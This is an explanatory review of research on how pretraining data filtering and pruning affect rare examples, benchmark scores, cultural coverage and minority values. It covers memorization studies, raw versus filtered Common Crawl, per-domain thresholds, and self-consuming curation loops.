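Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, put the argument to the test. An image's memorization score is

P(correct, if the model trained on the image) − P(correct, if it did not).

Retraining a model without each image in turn would take millions of runs, so Feldman and Zhang (2020) trained 2,000 models on random 70% samples of ImageNet and 4,000 on samples of CIFAR-100. They gave each image a memorization score, which is how much more often models classified it correctly if they had trained on it. About 32% of ImageNet's training images scored at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, somewhat more than the 2.6 points lost by removing an equally large random set.

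Feldman and Zhang (2020) found 1,015 pairs in CIFAR-100 in which one memorized training image strongly affected the model's answer on one test image. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, lowered overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop. Feldman's long-tail theory predicts this, since it holds that a rare example helps with its own subpopulation and little else.

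Some of this benefit is an artifact. In the pairs with the strongest effects, the training and test images were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session, so the model had in effect seen the test image. But more than 80% of the effects were weaker, and most of those pairs were similar images from different sources.

Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) suppressed memorization directly in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They also gave every image a random label and penalized the network whenever an extra output layer could predict that label from the network's internal representation. On the full ImageNet, the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. It lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 and didn't help on small subsets of ImageNet. On a version of ImageNet with very unequal class sizes, the penalty left the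 model unable to classify the rare classes correctly.

These results suggest that memorization matters most where examples are few. The penalty mostly pushed memorization into earlier layers of the network, so the gain on the full ImageNet doesn't show that a model doesn't need memorization. When Becker and colleagues applied the penalty to every layer, the gain disappeared.

Losing rare examples may also affect more than their own categories. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized examples help a model handle new combinations of rare features. If so, testing each rare category separately would underestimate the damage.

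### When pruning hurts weak classes, and when it helps

The number of examples left in each class seems to strongly affect how far worst-class accuracy falls. At a keep rate of 30%, pruning with GraNd reduced worst-class accuracy by a relative 9% on CIFAR-10, 66% on CIFAR-100 and 94% on TinyImageNet. CIFAR-10 still had 1,500 images per class on average, while the other two had 150. CIFAR-10 is also an easier dataset with fewer classes, so class size may not explain the whole difference.

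Light pruning can be harmless or even useful. Worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 35.8% with the full dataset and 39.0% when GraNd kept 80% of it, but fell to 31.7% when GraNd kept 50% and 12.3% when it kept 30%.

Pruning is more likely to lower accuracy on rare classes if the method ignores class labels, because it can then remove a class entirely. How much it removes from a class the model handles badly depends on how its score relates to difficulty. Pruning by Forgetting tends to remove more from easy classes, whereas pruning by Dynamic Uncertainty removes more from hard ones. A quality filter that gives Scots low scores would resemble Dynamic Uncertainty if the model already handled Scots badly.

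Pruning can also help a minority if it removes majority examples that carry a misleading cue. In the Waterbirds dataset, most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of forest, so a model can do well by using the background, but it then fails on water birds in a forest. Suppose 950 water birds appear in front of water and 50 in front of forest. If a developer keeps all 50 forest images and a random 50 of the water images, and balances the land birds in the same way, the background no longer predicts the type of bird.

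Vysogorets and colleagues applied their quotas to the four combinations of bird and background. This substantially improved accuracy on the worst combination, making it comparable to that of more complicated methods that use the full dataset. Average accuracy dropped sharply at keep rates of 40% or less, partly because the usual average for this dataset gives most of the weight to the common combinations.

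The method works only if the developer knows which images belong to the minority or can identify them from the model's errors. A filter that kept the most typical pictures of each type of bird would probably remove the water birds in forests first and strengthen the misleading background cue.

### From labeled images to web text

These experiments support a general concern about the tail of web text, but their numbers don't transfer to text filters. Most pruning scores favor hard examples, whereas quality filters favor pages that look educational or well written. GraNd's collapse at a 30% keep rate is therefore weak evidence of how FineWeb-Edu filtering would affect accuracy at 15%. Image datasets also contain much less junk than a web crawl, so there is more to gain from filtering a crawl. Sorscher and colleagues suggest that ImageNet may be harder to prune because its creators had already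 removed uninformative images.

Scale also affects how well the image results apply to web text. A topic that makes up 0.1% of a billion pages still has 100,000 pages after a filter keeps a tenth of it, far more than any class in CIFAR-100. The image results are more relevant to subjects with a few dozen pages, and Feldman's argument is more relevant to facts that appear only once. Memorization may also work differently in text, because image models often train on the same data a hundred times or more, while a language model may train on a page only once or a few times. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks, but such tests are still much smaller than pretraining on the web. The evidence about filtering in web pretraining is mixed.

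A developer could set class quotas for web text by measuring a model's loss on held-out pages from each topic or dialect and keeping more pages from the categories where the loss is high. But web pages have no correct label to check against, and a high loss can mean either that the model needs more examples or that the pages are garbled. Someone would have to read a sample from each category before raising its quota.

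## When filtered pretraining data does worse than unfiltered data

Filtering web text usually improves a language model's benchmark scores when the training budget is too small to use the whole crawl. A large model that trains for long enough can score higher when trained on the raw crawl. Filtering can also lower scores at any budget if the test covers material that the filter dropped.

### Raw Common Crawl against five filters

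*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* measures the best result a model can get from a fixed pool of text, regardless of how much compute training takes. The researchers drew 670 million tokens at random from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions, and trained models of several sizes on each version and on the unfiltered pool.

| Version | What the filter requires | Keep rate | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
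| Raw pool | Nothing | 100% | 670 million |
| Stop words | At least two very common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | Few repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | A high score from a language detector | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | All of the above and similar rules | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb's rules, deduplication and the DCLM-fasttext classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

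They compared the models by loss, which is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The test text came from C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia (a collection of texts written by a language model). All three are clean English, so the test should favor the models trained on filtered data.

Models with 15 million parameters trained on the raw pool looked unlikely to catch up with those trained on four of the five filtered versions, even after 100 billion tokens. At 330 million parameters and above, models trained on the raw pool beat those trained on all five filtered versions with enough training, and larger models did so earlier. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a one-billion-parameter model trained on the raw pool. Results on three easy question-answering benchmarks were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

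Repetition probably explains much of this. A training run of 10 billion tokens goes through the raw pool about 15 times but through the RefinedWeb version about 115 times, and a model learns less from each repeat. The DCLM version had so few tokens that the comparison was arguably unfair, so the researchers repeated the test with a DCLM version of 100 million tokens. It still did worse than the raw pool and the looser filters when the model was large enough.

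Large models also tolerated text that was much worse than ordinary web pages. The researchers took extra web pages, shuffled the words in each one, and added them to the pool. At 330 million parameters, adding twice as much shuffled text as real text eventually lowered the loss. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris", so the model can learn that the words are connected. The benefit disappeared for the first token of a document, where the model cannot tell whether the text is shuffled.

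### Why a small model needs the filter more

*A Bitter Lesson* includes a simple mathematical model of why size matters. A linear predictor has to learn several unrelated tasks, and its rank, *r*, limits how many it can represent. If the tasks also have unrelated outputs and equally strong signals, the best predictor learns the *r* most common tasks, and

extra squared error ∝ total share of the tasks it leaves out.

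Suppose the data consists of spam (40%), news (30%), recipes (20%), beekeeping (8%) and poetry (2%), and the predictor can learn three tasks. Without a filter, it learns spam, news and recipes. If a filter removes the spam, it learns news, recipes and beekeeping, so the filter helps it learn a rare subject. A predictor that can learn all five tasks gains nothing from the filter, and if the filter also removes the poetry, it no longer learns poetry.

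Transformers aren't linear predictors, but the example matches the experiments and is relevant to the tail. A small model trained on raw data may learn little about rare subjects because common junk uses up its capacity. Filtering out the junk could then improve its knowledge of rare subjects, if the filter keeps enough pages about them.

### Extrapolating to the whole crawl

A pool of 670 million tokens is tiny compared with the 240 trillion in the crawl it came from. To test whether the result held at larger scales, the researchers repeated the comparison with RefinedWeb on pools of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters.

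Larger pools needed disproportionately more training before the raw data overtook RefinedWeb. For the model with one billion parameters, this took about one pass through 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion, and ten passes through 10 billion. For a model with 80 million parameters, the raw data overtook RefinedWeb on the smallest pool but not on the largest.

Extending the trend to all 240 trillion tokens gives a crossing point near 10^30 arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times the paper's estimate for the largest current pretraining runs, and ten times the size of the runs that one forecast expects by 2030. The required model can be worked out from the usual approximation,

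operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Four passes through the crawl would be 960 trillion tokens, which implies a model of about 170 trillion parameters. The researchers also tried a fixed ratio of 600 training tokens per parameter, which implies about 17 trillion parameters and 40 passes. Either way, models trained today are far below the predicted crossing point for the full crawl.

The extrapolation covers a factor of 24,000 in pool size, and a larger crawl contains more duplicates, so the true crossing point could be very different. The experiments also didn't include synthetic data, mixture-of-experts models or post-training. They are good evidence that discarded web text contains something useful, but they don't show that a developer with an ordinary budget should stop filtering.

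They also do not measure the tail directly. Training on raw data could lower the average loss on clean English without improving predictions about any rare subject, or greatly improve those predictions without noticeably changing the average.

### Better benchmarks, worse predictions

Nait Saada and colleagues, most of them at Apple, removed repetition from the comparison by always keeping enough text after filtering that no model had to train on the same page twice. They filtered RedPajama-V2, a web collection of 32 trillion tokens, using several trusted collections as the classifier's reference set. They trained models of 350 million parameters on 8 billion tokens each.

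Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose as the filter became stricter. The exception was a classifier trained to prefer mathematical pages. Its strictest setting lowered accuracy, presumably because the selection became too specialized.

Loss on the reference set itself, by contrast, usually fell at first and then rose as the filter got stricter, even though the selected pages looked more and more like the trusted texts. With two of the reference sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the trusted texts worse than a model trained on unfiltered data did. Loss improved steadily only when ARC-Easy was the reference set.

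To interpret this, suppose a model learns the distribution of its training data perfectly. Its loss on the reference set is then

loss = entropy of the reference set + KL(reference set, training data).

The first term doesn't depend on the filter. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the training data represents the reference set, so a rising loss means the training data is becoming less representative of that set.

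Filtered data can do worse than unfiltered data because the classifier ranks a page by how much more common that kind of page is in the reference set than on the web. Suppose textbooks make up 1% of the web and 30% of the reference set, essays 19% and 50%, and chat 80% and 20%. The ratios of reference share to web share are then 30, 2.6 and 0.25. A filter that keeps the top 1% of pages keeps only textbooks, although essays and chat make up 70% of the reference set.

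Nait Saada and colleagues divided a reference set into ten parts by classifier score and found that, as the filter became stricter, loss fell steadily on the highest-scoring part but rose sharply on the lowest-scoring part. The filter was dropping text that resembled much of the reference set because that text also resembled the ordinary web. Accuracy still improved because the highest-scoring part happened to be closest to the benchmark questions.

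They conclude that quality filters work mainly by removing bad text. To support this, they built a large reference set from the top 20% of web pages, trained a second classifier on it, and kept the top 1%. A model trained on that 1% scored 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for one trained on the large reference set. But the reference set was a loosely filtered crawl, so the result doesn't show that filtered web pages beat a large collection of carefully chosen books.

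In another test, the researchers sorted web pages into separate bands by score and trained a model on each. Models trained on middle bands predicted text from the top 5% better than a model trained on the top 5% did. The researchers suggest the middle bands may be more diverse. If so, a very strict filter can make a model worse even at predicting the kind of page the filter scores highest.

Filters should help less when the data contains little bad text to remove. In *FineVision*, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) cleaned and combined more than 200 datasets for training models that answer questions about images, then had AI judges score every exchange for formatting, relevance and two aspects of how well it used the image. On formatting, 97.2% of the exchanges scored 4 or 5 out of 5. Training only on exchanges above a threshold, on one score or all four, generally did no better than training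 on everything. They limit this conclusion to their own simple scores, since other teams have reported gains from different selection methods.

### Held-out perplexity as a measure of loss

Benchmarks test a narrow range of subjects, so an auditor also needs to measure how well the model predicts ordinary text from the unfiltered corpus. Perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss, measures this. The model must not have trained on the test pages.

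In experiments by Wettig and colleagues, filtering with FineWeb-Edu raised perplexity on such pages from 12.1 to 14.7, which means the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token fell from 8.3% to 6.8%. Most of the increase came from which pages the filter chose within each category. Copying only the filter's topic shares gave a perplexity of 12.6, copying only its format shares gave 12.3, and copying both gave 12.9.

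Some of the increase comes from predicting spam less well, which few developers would mind, but the filtered model was almost certainly worse at predicting ordinary pages too. Spam and ads make up only 2.2% of the unfiltered corpus. The average loss rose by ln(14.7/12.1), or 0.195, so if spam and ads were the only cause, loss on them would have had to rise by 0.195/0.022, or about 8.9, multiplying their perplexity by more than 7,000. Even with product pages included, perplexity on the two formats together would have had to quadruple.

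Rules and deduplication had already cut the "unfiltered" corpus in this comparison from 1.6 trillion tokens to 200 billion. Its perplexity does not measure the text lost in those earlier steps. To measure the loss from the whole pipeline, an auditor should set aside test pages before the first filter.

The overall figure also hides the tail. Average loss is the sum of each category's loss multiplied by its share of the test tokens:

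ln(perplexity) = Σ *p* × loss.

If a category makes up 0.1% of the tokens and its perplexity doubles, overall perplexity rises only from 12.10 to 12.11. An auditor should therefore collect test pages for each rare category and report their perplexity separately. Comparing the model with one trained on a random subset of the same size then shows how much of any increase is due to the filter. The auditor should also read the test pages, because a model can get better at real diaries in Scots while getting worse at garbled pages with the same label.

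### A separate threshold for each domain

Wettig and colleagues also tested a way to control how a filter changes the mix of topics and formats. A developer first decides how many tokens to take from each of the 576 combinations of topic and format, then uses the quality filter to pick the highest-scoring pages in each. The cut-off is therefore lower in combinations where pages tend to score low.

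Fashion and beauty made up 2.4% of the corpus, or about 4.8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu applied a single cut-off to all categories and kept only about 90 million of those tokens. Keeping the top 15% of each category by the same score would retain 720 million.

However, the researchers chose a different mix to raise scores on two benchmarks, MMLU, which tests academic and professional knowledge, and HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of an everyday situation. They trained 512 small models on random mixes, fitted a statistical model that predicted benchmark loss from the mix, and searched for the mix with the lowest predicted loss. No category could grow by more than a factor of 6.5. They then trained models of one billion parameters on the resulting data.

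| Training data | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quality filter | 30.3% | 57.5% | 51.6% |
| Chosen mix, no quality filter | 32.7% | 60.1% | 54.6% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 34.3% | 56.0% | 54.2% |
| FineWeb-Edu with chosen mix | 34.2% | 62.5% | 56.2% |
| DCLM-fasttext | 33.4% | 59.0% | 55.1% |
| DCLM-fasttext with chosen mix | 33.8% | 63.1% | 56.1% |

FineWeb-Edu alone did worse than unfiltered data on HellaSwag, but the new mix did better than both. The best mix for HellaSwag contained extra pages on home and hobbies and on fashion and beauty, which FineWeb-Edu's filter mostly removes. The best mix for MMLU contained much more science, history and health. Whether a page counts as high quality therefore depends partly on which test the developer cares about.

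The average exaggerates the benefit because the researchers tuned the mix to two of the nine benchmarks. On the other seven, FineWeb-Edu's average rose by 1.6 points and DCLM-fasttext's by 0.7. These gains come from the new mix and the separate cut-offs together, so they can't show what the cut-offs would do with the corpus's original mix.

Separate cut-offs also protect only the categories they are set for. If a filter gives Scots a low score, a beekeeper's diary in Scots will still rank below standard English diaries with the same topic and format.

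### CuraWeb's rules and sampler

Li, Zhou and colleagues applied a similar idea at an earlier stage when they built CuraWeb. A standard rule drops any page in which fewer than 80% of the characters are letters, which removes a lot of mathematics. They lowered this threshold to 26%, removed or relaxed seven other rules, and let pages labeled as mathematics, science or code skip the rules. The new rules kept 34.2 billion of 39.1 billion pages, while the old ones would have kept 12.7 billion.

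Their final step is a sampler that considers quality and diversity together. It sorts the remaining pages into about 49,000 clusters by meaning, and a page gets a high diversity score if its cluster is loosely packed and far from the others. Its quality score adds up ratings for knowledge, educational value, helpfulness and reasoning. The combined score is

score = 0.6 × quality + 0.4 × diversity.

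When quality and diversity are each measured from 0 to 1, a page with a quality of 1 and a diversity of 0.2 scores 0.68 overall, while a page with a quality of 0.5 and a diversity of 1 scores 0.70. An unusual page can therefore score higher than a better page on a subject that many other pages cover.

The sampler then draws pages with probability proportional to

*x*^*n* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*x* − *a*))),

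where *x* is the combined score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A larger *n* favors high scores more strongly, and the denominator suppresses pages that score below *a*, more abruptly if *k* is large. If *n* were 4, a page scoring 0.8 would be 16 times as likely to survive as one scoring 0.4, even before the suppression.

This design can't keep every rare page. An earlier filter drops pages with very low quality ratings no matter how unusual they are, and the 0.6 weight still favors quality in the final draw. The sampler slightly lowered the diversity of broad domains.

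Replacing the sampler with a uniform random draw lowered benchmark performance. But a uniform draw ignores both quality and diversity, so this test can't show whether the diversity score helped. The developers would need to compare the sampler with a version that uses the quality score alone. The benefit of CuraWeb's curation did persist with longer training, with a lead over DCLM of 1.8 points after 200 billion tokens and 1.95 after a trillion.

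### What filtering can do to rare facts

A filter can remove errors as well as knowledge. *A Bitter Lesson* includes a formula for when the trade is worthwhile. Suppose a model answers a question by looking at similar training examples, and the probability it gives to an answer is the share of those examples that support it. If the correct answer has a share of *P*, and the filter retains a fraction *r*_c of the correct examples and *r*_w of the wrong ones, the new probability is

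*P**r*_c / (*P**r*_c + (1 − *P*)*r*_w).

The filter helps only if it retains a larger fraction of the correct examples than of the wrong ones.

For instance, suppose 50 pages say which bee a certain parasite lives on, and 40 of them are right. If the filter keeps 20% of the correct pages and 10% of the wrong ones, the model's probability for the right answer rises from 80% to 89%. But if most of the correct pages are beekeepers' forum posts and the wrong ones are polished articles, the filter might keep 5% of the correct pages and 20% of the wrong ones, and the probability would fall from 80% to 50%.

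The researchers checked how often web pages contradict the facts tested by MMLU. For four subjects, they searched Common Crawl for pages with matching keywords and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported the correct answer. On average, they found between two and six supporting pages per question. In every subject, supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by at least 12 to 1, so a filter had few errors to remove.

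Filtering could easily remove the evidence, though. If only two pages in a pool state a fact, a filter that keeps a random 13% of pages will lose both about 76% of the time, and one that keeps a random 2.1% will lose both about 96% of the time. A page's wording may also matter less than its presence, since the large models in the shuffling experiment learned from pages with no grammar.

These calculations don't show how many facts a real model loses. A direct test would group questions by the number of pages in the raw data that state the answer, then compare models trained on the raw data, the filtered data and a random subset of the same size. If the filter harms rare facts, the filtered model should fall furthest behind on questions with the fewest supporting pages.

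### Unfamiliar mathematics problems

Diverse training data may matter most when a test differs from the developer's starting material. Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SPARQ* by fine-tuning Gemma-2-9B, Google's language model, on synthetic mathematics problems. They generated new problems from a set of 7,500 and had the model try each one 16 times. They gave harder problems higher quality scores but dropped those that the model almost never or almost always solved. They measured diversity by counting the different skills that a set of problems required.

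Researchers selected training sets of up to 32,768 problems from a pool of about 150,000, choosing them for quality, for diversity, for both, or at random. Selecting for quality worked better than selecting for diversity on new problems from the original source, but selecting for diversity worked better on AIME, a harder competition exam. There, the model trained on diverse problems solved 25% of the questions at least once in 96 attempts, compared with 19% for the model trained on random problems. This advantage was clear only when the models had at least 16 attempts. Selecting for both quality and diversity gave the best or nearly the best results on both tests.

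A six-point gain may amount to only a few questions, since each AIME exam has 15. The quality score also measures difficulty, so it is more like an image-pruning score than a web filter's preference for good writing. And diversity didn't always help. When Havrilla and colleagues generated problems in ways meant to add variety, the resulting models did worse on both tests than models trained on problems from the simplest method. But the simplest method produced more usable problems, so the training sets differed in size.

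### Cultural coverage in image models

The clearest evidence of harm to particular groups comes from a study of a language filter. *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) trained models that match images with text on three versions of a large web dataset: only pairs with English captions, pairs in all languages, and the same worldwide images with every caption translated into English. Each model trained on 10 billion pairs, with three models per version to estimate random variation.

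The first four tests in the table use images from many countries. Dollar Street and GeoDE show everyday objects, Google Landmarks shows famous places, and MaRVL shows concepts chosen by speakers of five languages. ImageNet and COCO contain mostly Western images.

| Test | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Google Landmarks | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
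| GeoDE | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| MaRVL | 68.3% | 69.1% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| COCO, finding the caption | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% |
| COCO, finding the image | 42.9% | 38.1% | 37.8% |

The English-only model sometimes mistook non-Western landmarks for Western ones, such as the Milad Tower in Iran for the CN Tower in Canada. It was also less accurate on images from poorer households. On Dollar Street, which records each household's income, its accuracy was 29.9% for homes with less than $200 a month and 62.4% for the richest group. Using the translated worldwide data reduced this gap from 32.5 points to 27.4. A developer who looked only at ImageNet and COCO would miss these problems and keep the English filter.

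Translation accounts for much of the improvement. With captions in their original languages, the worldwide data barely raised accuracy on Dollar Street, perhaps because the test labels are in English. So a filter that drops a page because of its language can also drop an image that could have been useful with a translated caption.

Every model trained on the same number of pairs, so adding worldwide images meant training on fewer English pairs. This probably explains part of the drop in scores on Western tests, and a longer run might reduce that drop.

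Pouget and colleagues also found that models trained first on worldwide data and then briefly on English pairs could match or beat the English-only models on the Western tests, while remaining better on the culturally diverse ones. Models that started with English data still lagged on the culturally diverse tests after fine-tuning on worldwide data, so fine-tuning may not be enough to repair the effects of an early filter.

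An English filter can have effects similar to those of a preference-based filter. The CLIP filter that Hong and colleagues audited kept English captions at 1.6 times the overall rate, so it would probably cause some of the same harm. It's unclear how much, because the filter also removes mismatched captions, which should help the model.

### Conditions that decide the result

Filtering still gives better average benchmark scores when a developer can train on only a small part of the available web. The case for looser filters is stronger when good text is running out or when the model has to handle subjects and places that standard benchmarks leave out.

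| Condition | When filtering tends to do better | When raw or broader data tends to do better |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | The model is small. At 15 million parameters, raw data never looked likely to catch up with four of the five filters. | The model is large for its pool. From 330 million parameters, raw data won on a pool of 670 million tokens. |
| Training budget | Training ends before the model has learned much from the raw pool. | Training continues past the crossing point, which was about ten passes for a billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens. |
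| Repetition | The filtered data is large enough to avoid repeats, as in the tests by Nait Saada and colleagues. | The model must repeat a small filtered set many times. |
| Keep rate | The filter removes mostly junk, or a strict cut-off suits the benchmark. | The cut-off is so strict that it also removes useful kinds of text, which raises loss on the reference set or the wider web. |
| Choice of benchmark | The test covers school science or academic knowledge, such as ARC-Easy or MMLU. | The test covers everyday situations, places outside the West, or held-out web pages. |

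## Measuring the loss of minority values

A model can lose a minority's values without any drop in benchmark accuracy, because questions about values rarely have an agreed answer. Auditors need other measures, and the right one depends on what the filter removed.

A filter can remove text that states a value, such as an essay arguing that people have no right to take honey from bees. It can remove text by people who hold the value, such as a vegan gardener's notes on pruning apple trees. It can also remove preference labels (records of which answer a rater preferred) made by raters who hold the value.

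Any of these losses can occur without the others. A filter that favors encyclopedias might keep a neutral summary of the argument about honey and drop every page by someone who believes it. The model could then explain the view but would know little about how its supporters write about anything else. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) similarly distinguishes text about a group from text by its members, and treats the ability to model both as necessary for fairness.

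### A measure for each loss

For text that states a value, the auditor can sort the pages on a question by position and calculate the effective number of viewpoints. Suppose 60% of the pages about honey say that taking it is fine, 30% that it is fine if the beekeeper treats the bees well, 8% that beekeepers should take only the surplus, and 2% that nobody should take any. The effective number at order 1 is 2.58. If a filter removes just the 2%, the number falls by only 8%, to 2.38.

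The same calculation works on a model's output. *What and Whose Knowledge?* found that the diversity of claims in language models' answers has generally increased over time, which is evidence against a steady narrowing. But it counted claims about the world, not values. It also found that, on topics specific to one country, the models' knowledge reflected English sources more than local-language ones.

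For text by people who hold a value, a fixed list of positions is more useful. The auditor surveys members of the group, lists the positions they take, and measures what share of those positions still appears in the group's pages after filtering. For example, vegans disagree about honey from rescued hives, and a filter might keep only one side. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests letting the list vary between groups in this way. It also warns that coverage is not very informative unless real people support the positions, and that paraphrases of one position should count once.

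Coverage falls sharply when filtering removes a small position. In the honey example, it falls by 25%, from four of four positions to three. Like richness, though, it does not reflect how many pages survive, so the auditor should set a minimum number of pages for a position to count as covered.

OvertonBench applies the idea to chatbots. Its name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable. As *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, the benchmark groups people by their opinion on each of 60 questions. A judge model then predicts how well an answer would represent each person, from 1 to 5. A group counts as covered if its average rating is above 4, and the score is the share of groups covered.

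*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) adapts this measure to compromise statements and notes that longer texts could inflate it, so comparisons should use answers of similar length. Bland answers do not score well. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports a moderate negative correlation between coverage and political neutrality.

For preference labels, the auditor can train one reward model on all the labels and another on those that survive the filter, then measure how far each is from the group's survey answers. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, provides a method. A reward model scores every possible answer to a survey question, and a standard formula turns the scores into percentages. The match with a group is then

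alignment = average over questions of (1 − distance / greatest possible distance).

For answers with a natural order, the distance is the average number of steps responses would have to move to turn one set of percentages into the other. Suppose a group's answers to a four-option question are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and the reward model's are the reverse. The average move is one step out of a possible three, so alignment is 0.67 even though the two lean in opposite directions. A reward model that gave all four options the same score would have an alignment of 0.83.

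High scores can therefore reflect indifference. Elle tested seven reward models on PRISM, a dataset of conversations and ratings, using a different distance for unordered answers. Alignment with all participants together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930, and alignment depended more on the model than on the demographic group.

The ranking of groups was more consistent. On OpinionQA, which contains answers to 493 questions from American opinion surveys, the models' rankings of 60 groups had an average correlation of 0.67. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. Some of this agreement may arise because any model that is nearly indifferent between answers will match groups whose answers are evenly spread. Scoring a completely indifferent model alongside the real ones would show how much of the agreement this explains.

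### How one score averages over disagreement

Suppose a chatbot's user is grieving. When raters compare two replies, 70% always prefer a secular one and 30% always prefer a religious one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model learns a gap of

ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85

in favor of the secular reply. It would learn the same gap if every rater were undecided and picked the secular reply 70% of the time. Collecting more labels from the same people makes the estimate more precise, but the disagreement stays hidden. The labels also don't record how much each rater cares.

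Training a chatbot on these scores can turn a majority into near-unanimity. The usual method penalizes the chatbot for moving away from its starting point, and the best policy under that penalty is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(*r*/β),

where *r* is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If the two replies start out equally likely and β is 1, the chatbot gives the religious reply 30% of the time. If β is 0.2, the gap counts five times over, and the religious reply falls to 1.4%. A filter that uses the same scores, with a cut-off between the two replies, removes every religious one.

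Developers can avoid some of this loss if they know who gave each label. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links every rating to a profile of the participant who gave it. Its 1,500 participants include samples that match the British and American censuses. With such data, a developer can fit separate scores for different groups before deciding how to combine them.

### What repeated selection converges to

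Averaging does more damage when a developer selects again and again. Suppose 10% of a model's output is in a minority style that loses 70% of its pairings with the majority style. The developer draws random pairs, keeps the preferred item of each, and trains the next model on the kept items. If the style's share is *p*, both items have it with probability *p*², and exactly one has it with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). In a mixed pair, the minority item survives 30% of the time, so

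new share = *p*² + 0.3 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 0.6*p* + 0.4*p*².

The share falls to 6.4%, 4.0% and 2.5% over three rounds, and to 0.07% after ten. A mild dislike also reduces the share, but more slowly. If the style lost only 55% of its mixed pairings, its share would fall to 3.8% after ten rounds.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves what such a process converges to. The work was motivated by image generators. Midjourney, for instance, offers four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures, and later models can train on them.

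In their model, a person sees *K* random items and picks item *x* with probability proportional to e^*r*(*x*). When the next model trains only on the picks, the share of *x* is multiplied by

*H*(*x*) = average of *K*e^*r*(*x*) / (e^*r*(*x*) + total of e^*r* for the other *K* − 1 items).

For a rare style that loses 70% of its mixed pairings, this factor is about 0.6 with two items and 0.5 with four, so the style declines faster when there are more items to choose from.

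Let *r** be the highest reward among the first model's possible outputs, and let *p** be the first model's output restricted to items with that reward. The theorem is that

KL(*p**, *p*_t) → 0

as the number of rounds, *t*, grows. In other words, the model ends up producing only the items with the highest reward, in the same proportions to one another as at the start. In the example, the minority style disappears. The average of e^*r* rises in every round by at least (*K* − 1)/*K* times its variance, divided by e^*r**, so selection works fastest while the output is still varied.

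The proof relies on four assumptions:

1. One reward function describes all the choices, and it never changes.
2. Rewards have an upper limit, and the first model has a positive chance of producing items that reach it.
3. Each new model reproduces the distribution of its training data exactly.
4. All the training data comes from the previous model.

Real models meet the third assumption only roughly, but the effect appears in practice. Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, had it produce 50,000 images per round, and kept 2,500 for retraining. When the reward was a classifier's estimate that an image showed an airplane, airplanes came to dominate the output within ten rounds. A second reward measured only how confident the classifier was, whatever the class. The class shares still grew more unequal, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others.

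The assumption of a single reward function matters when people choose among more than two items. Suppose instead that 30% of the people choosing always take the minority style when they see it, and 70% always take the majority style. With pairs, the minority style still falls to 2.5% in three rounds. With four items, a person who wants the style needs to find only one example, and its share settles at about 12% instead of halving each round. With ten items, it settles at about 29%. So people who choose for themselves from a wide selection can preserve a minority style. If the developer replaces them with a reward model trained on their pairwise choices, the style disappears again.

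### What fresh real data changes

Ferbach and colleagues also analyzed a loop in which each round adds real data. If there are λ curated items for every real one, the average of e^*r* still ends up higher than in the real data. But if λ is below 1/(*K* − 1), the model cannot drift arbitrarily far, because

KL(*p*_t, real data) ≤ −ln(1 − λ(*K* − 1)).

This condition requires more than half of the data to be real when people choose from pairs, and more than three-quarters when they choose from four items. In the airplane dataset, the class shares stayed roughly equal with two real images for every curated one and confidence as the reward.

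In the example with pairs, the style's share settles at a level that depends on how much real data the developer adds. The last column shows the case where the developer ran the real data through the same selection once before adding it, which cut the style's share of that data from 10% to 6.4%.

| Real data in each round | Final share, unfiltered real data | Final share, filtered real data |
|---|---|---|
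| None | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 7.3% | 4.6% |
| 67% | 8.5% | 5.4% |

Even a little real data keeps the style from disappearing entirely here, but the style recovers most of its share only if the real data is plentiful and unfiltered.

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, relax earlier assumptions about preferences by letting raters disagree. They treat the disagreement as random variation around a common reward. Without real data, the loop still converges, but a small change in the rewards can change the outcome completely. If the share of real data is above 1 − 1/*K*, the loop converges to a single mix, and small changes in the rewards have only small effects.

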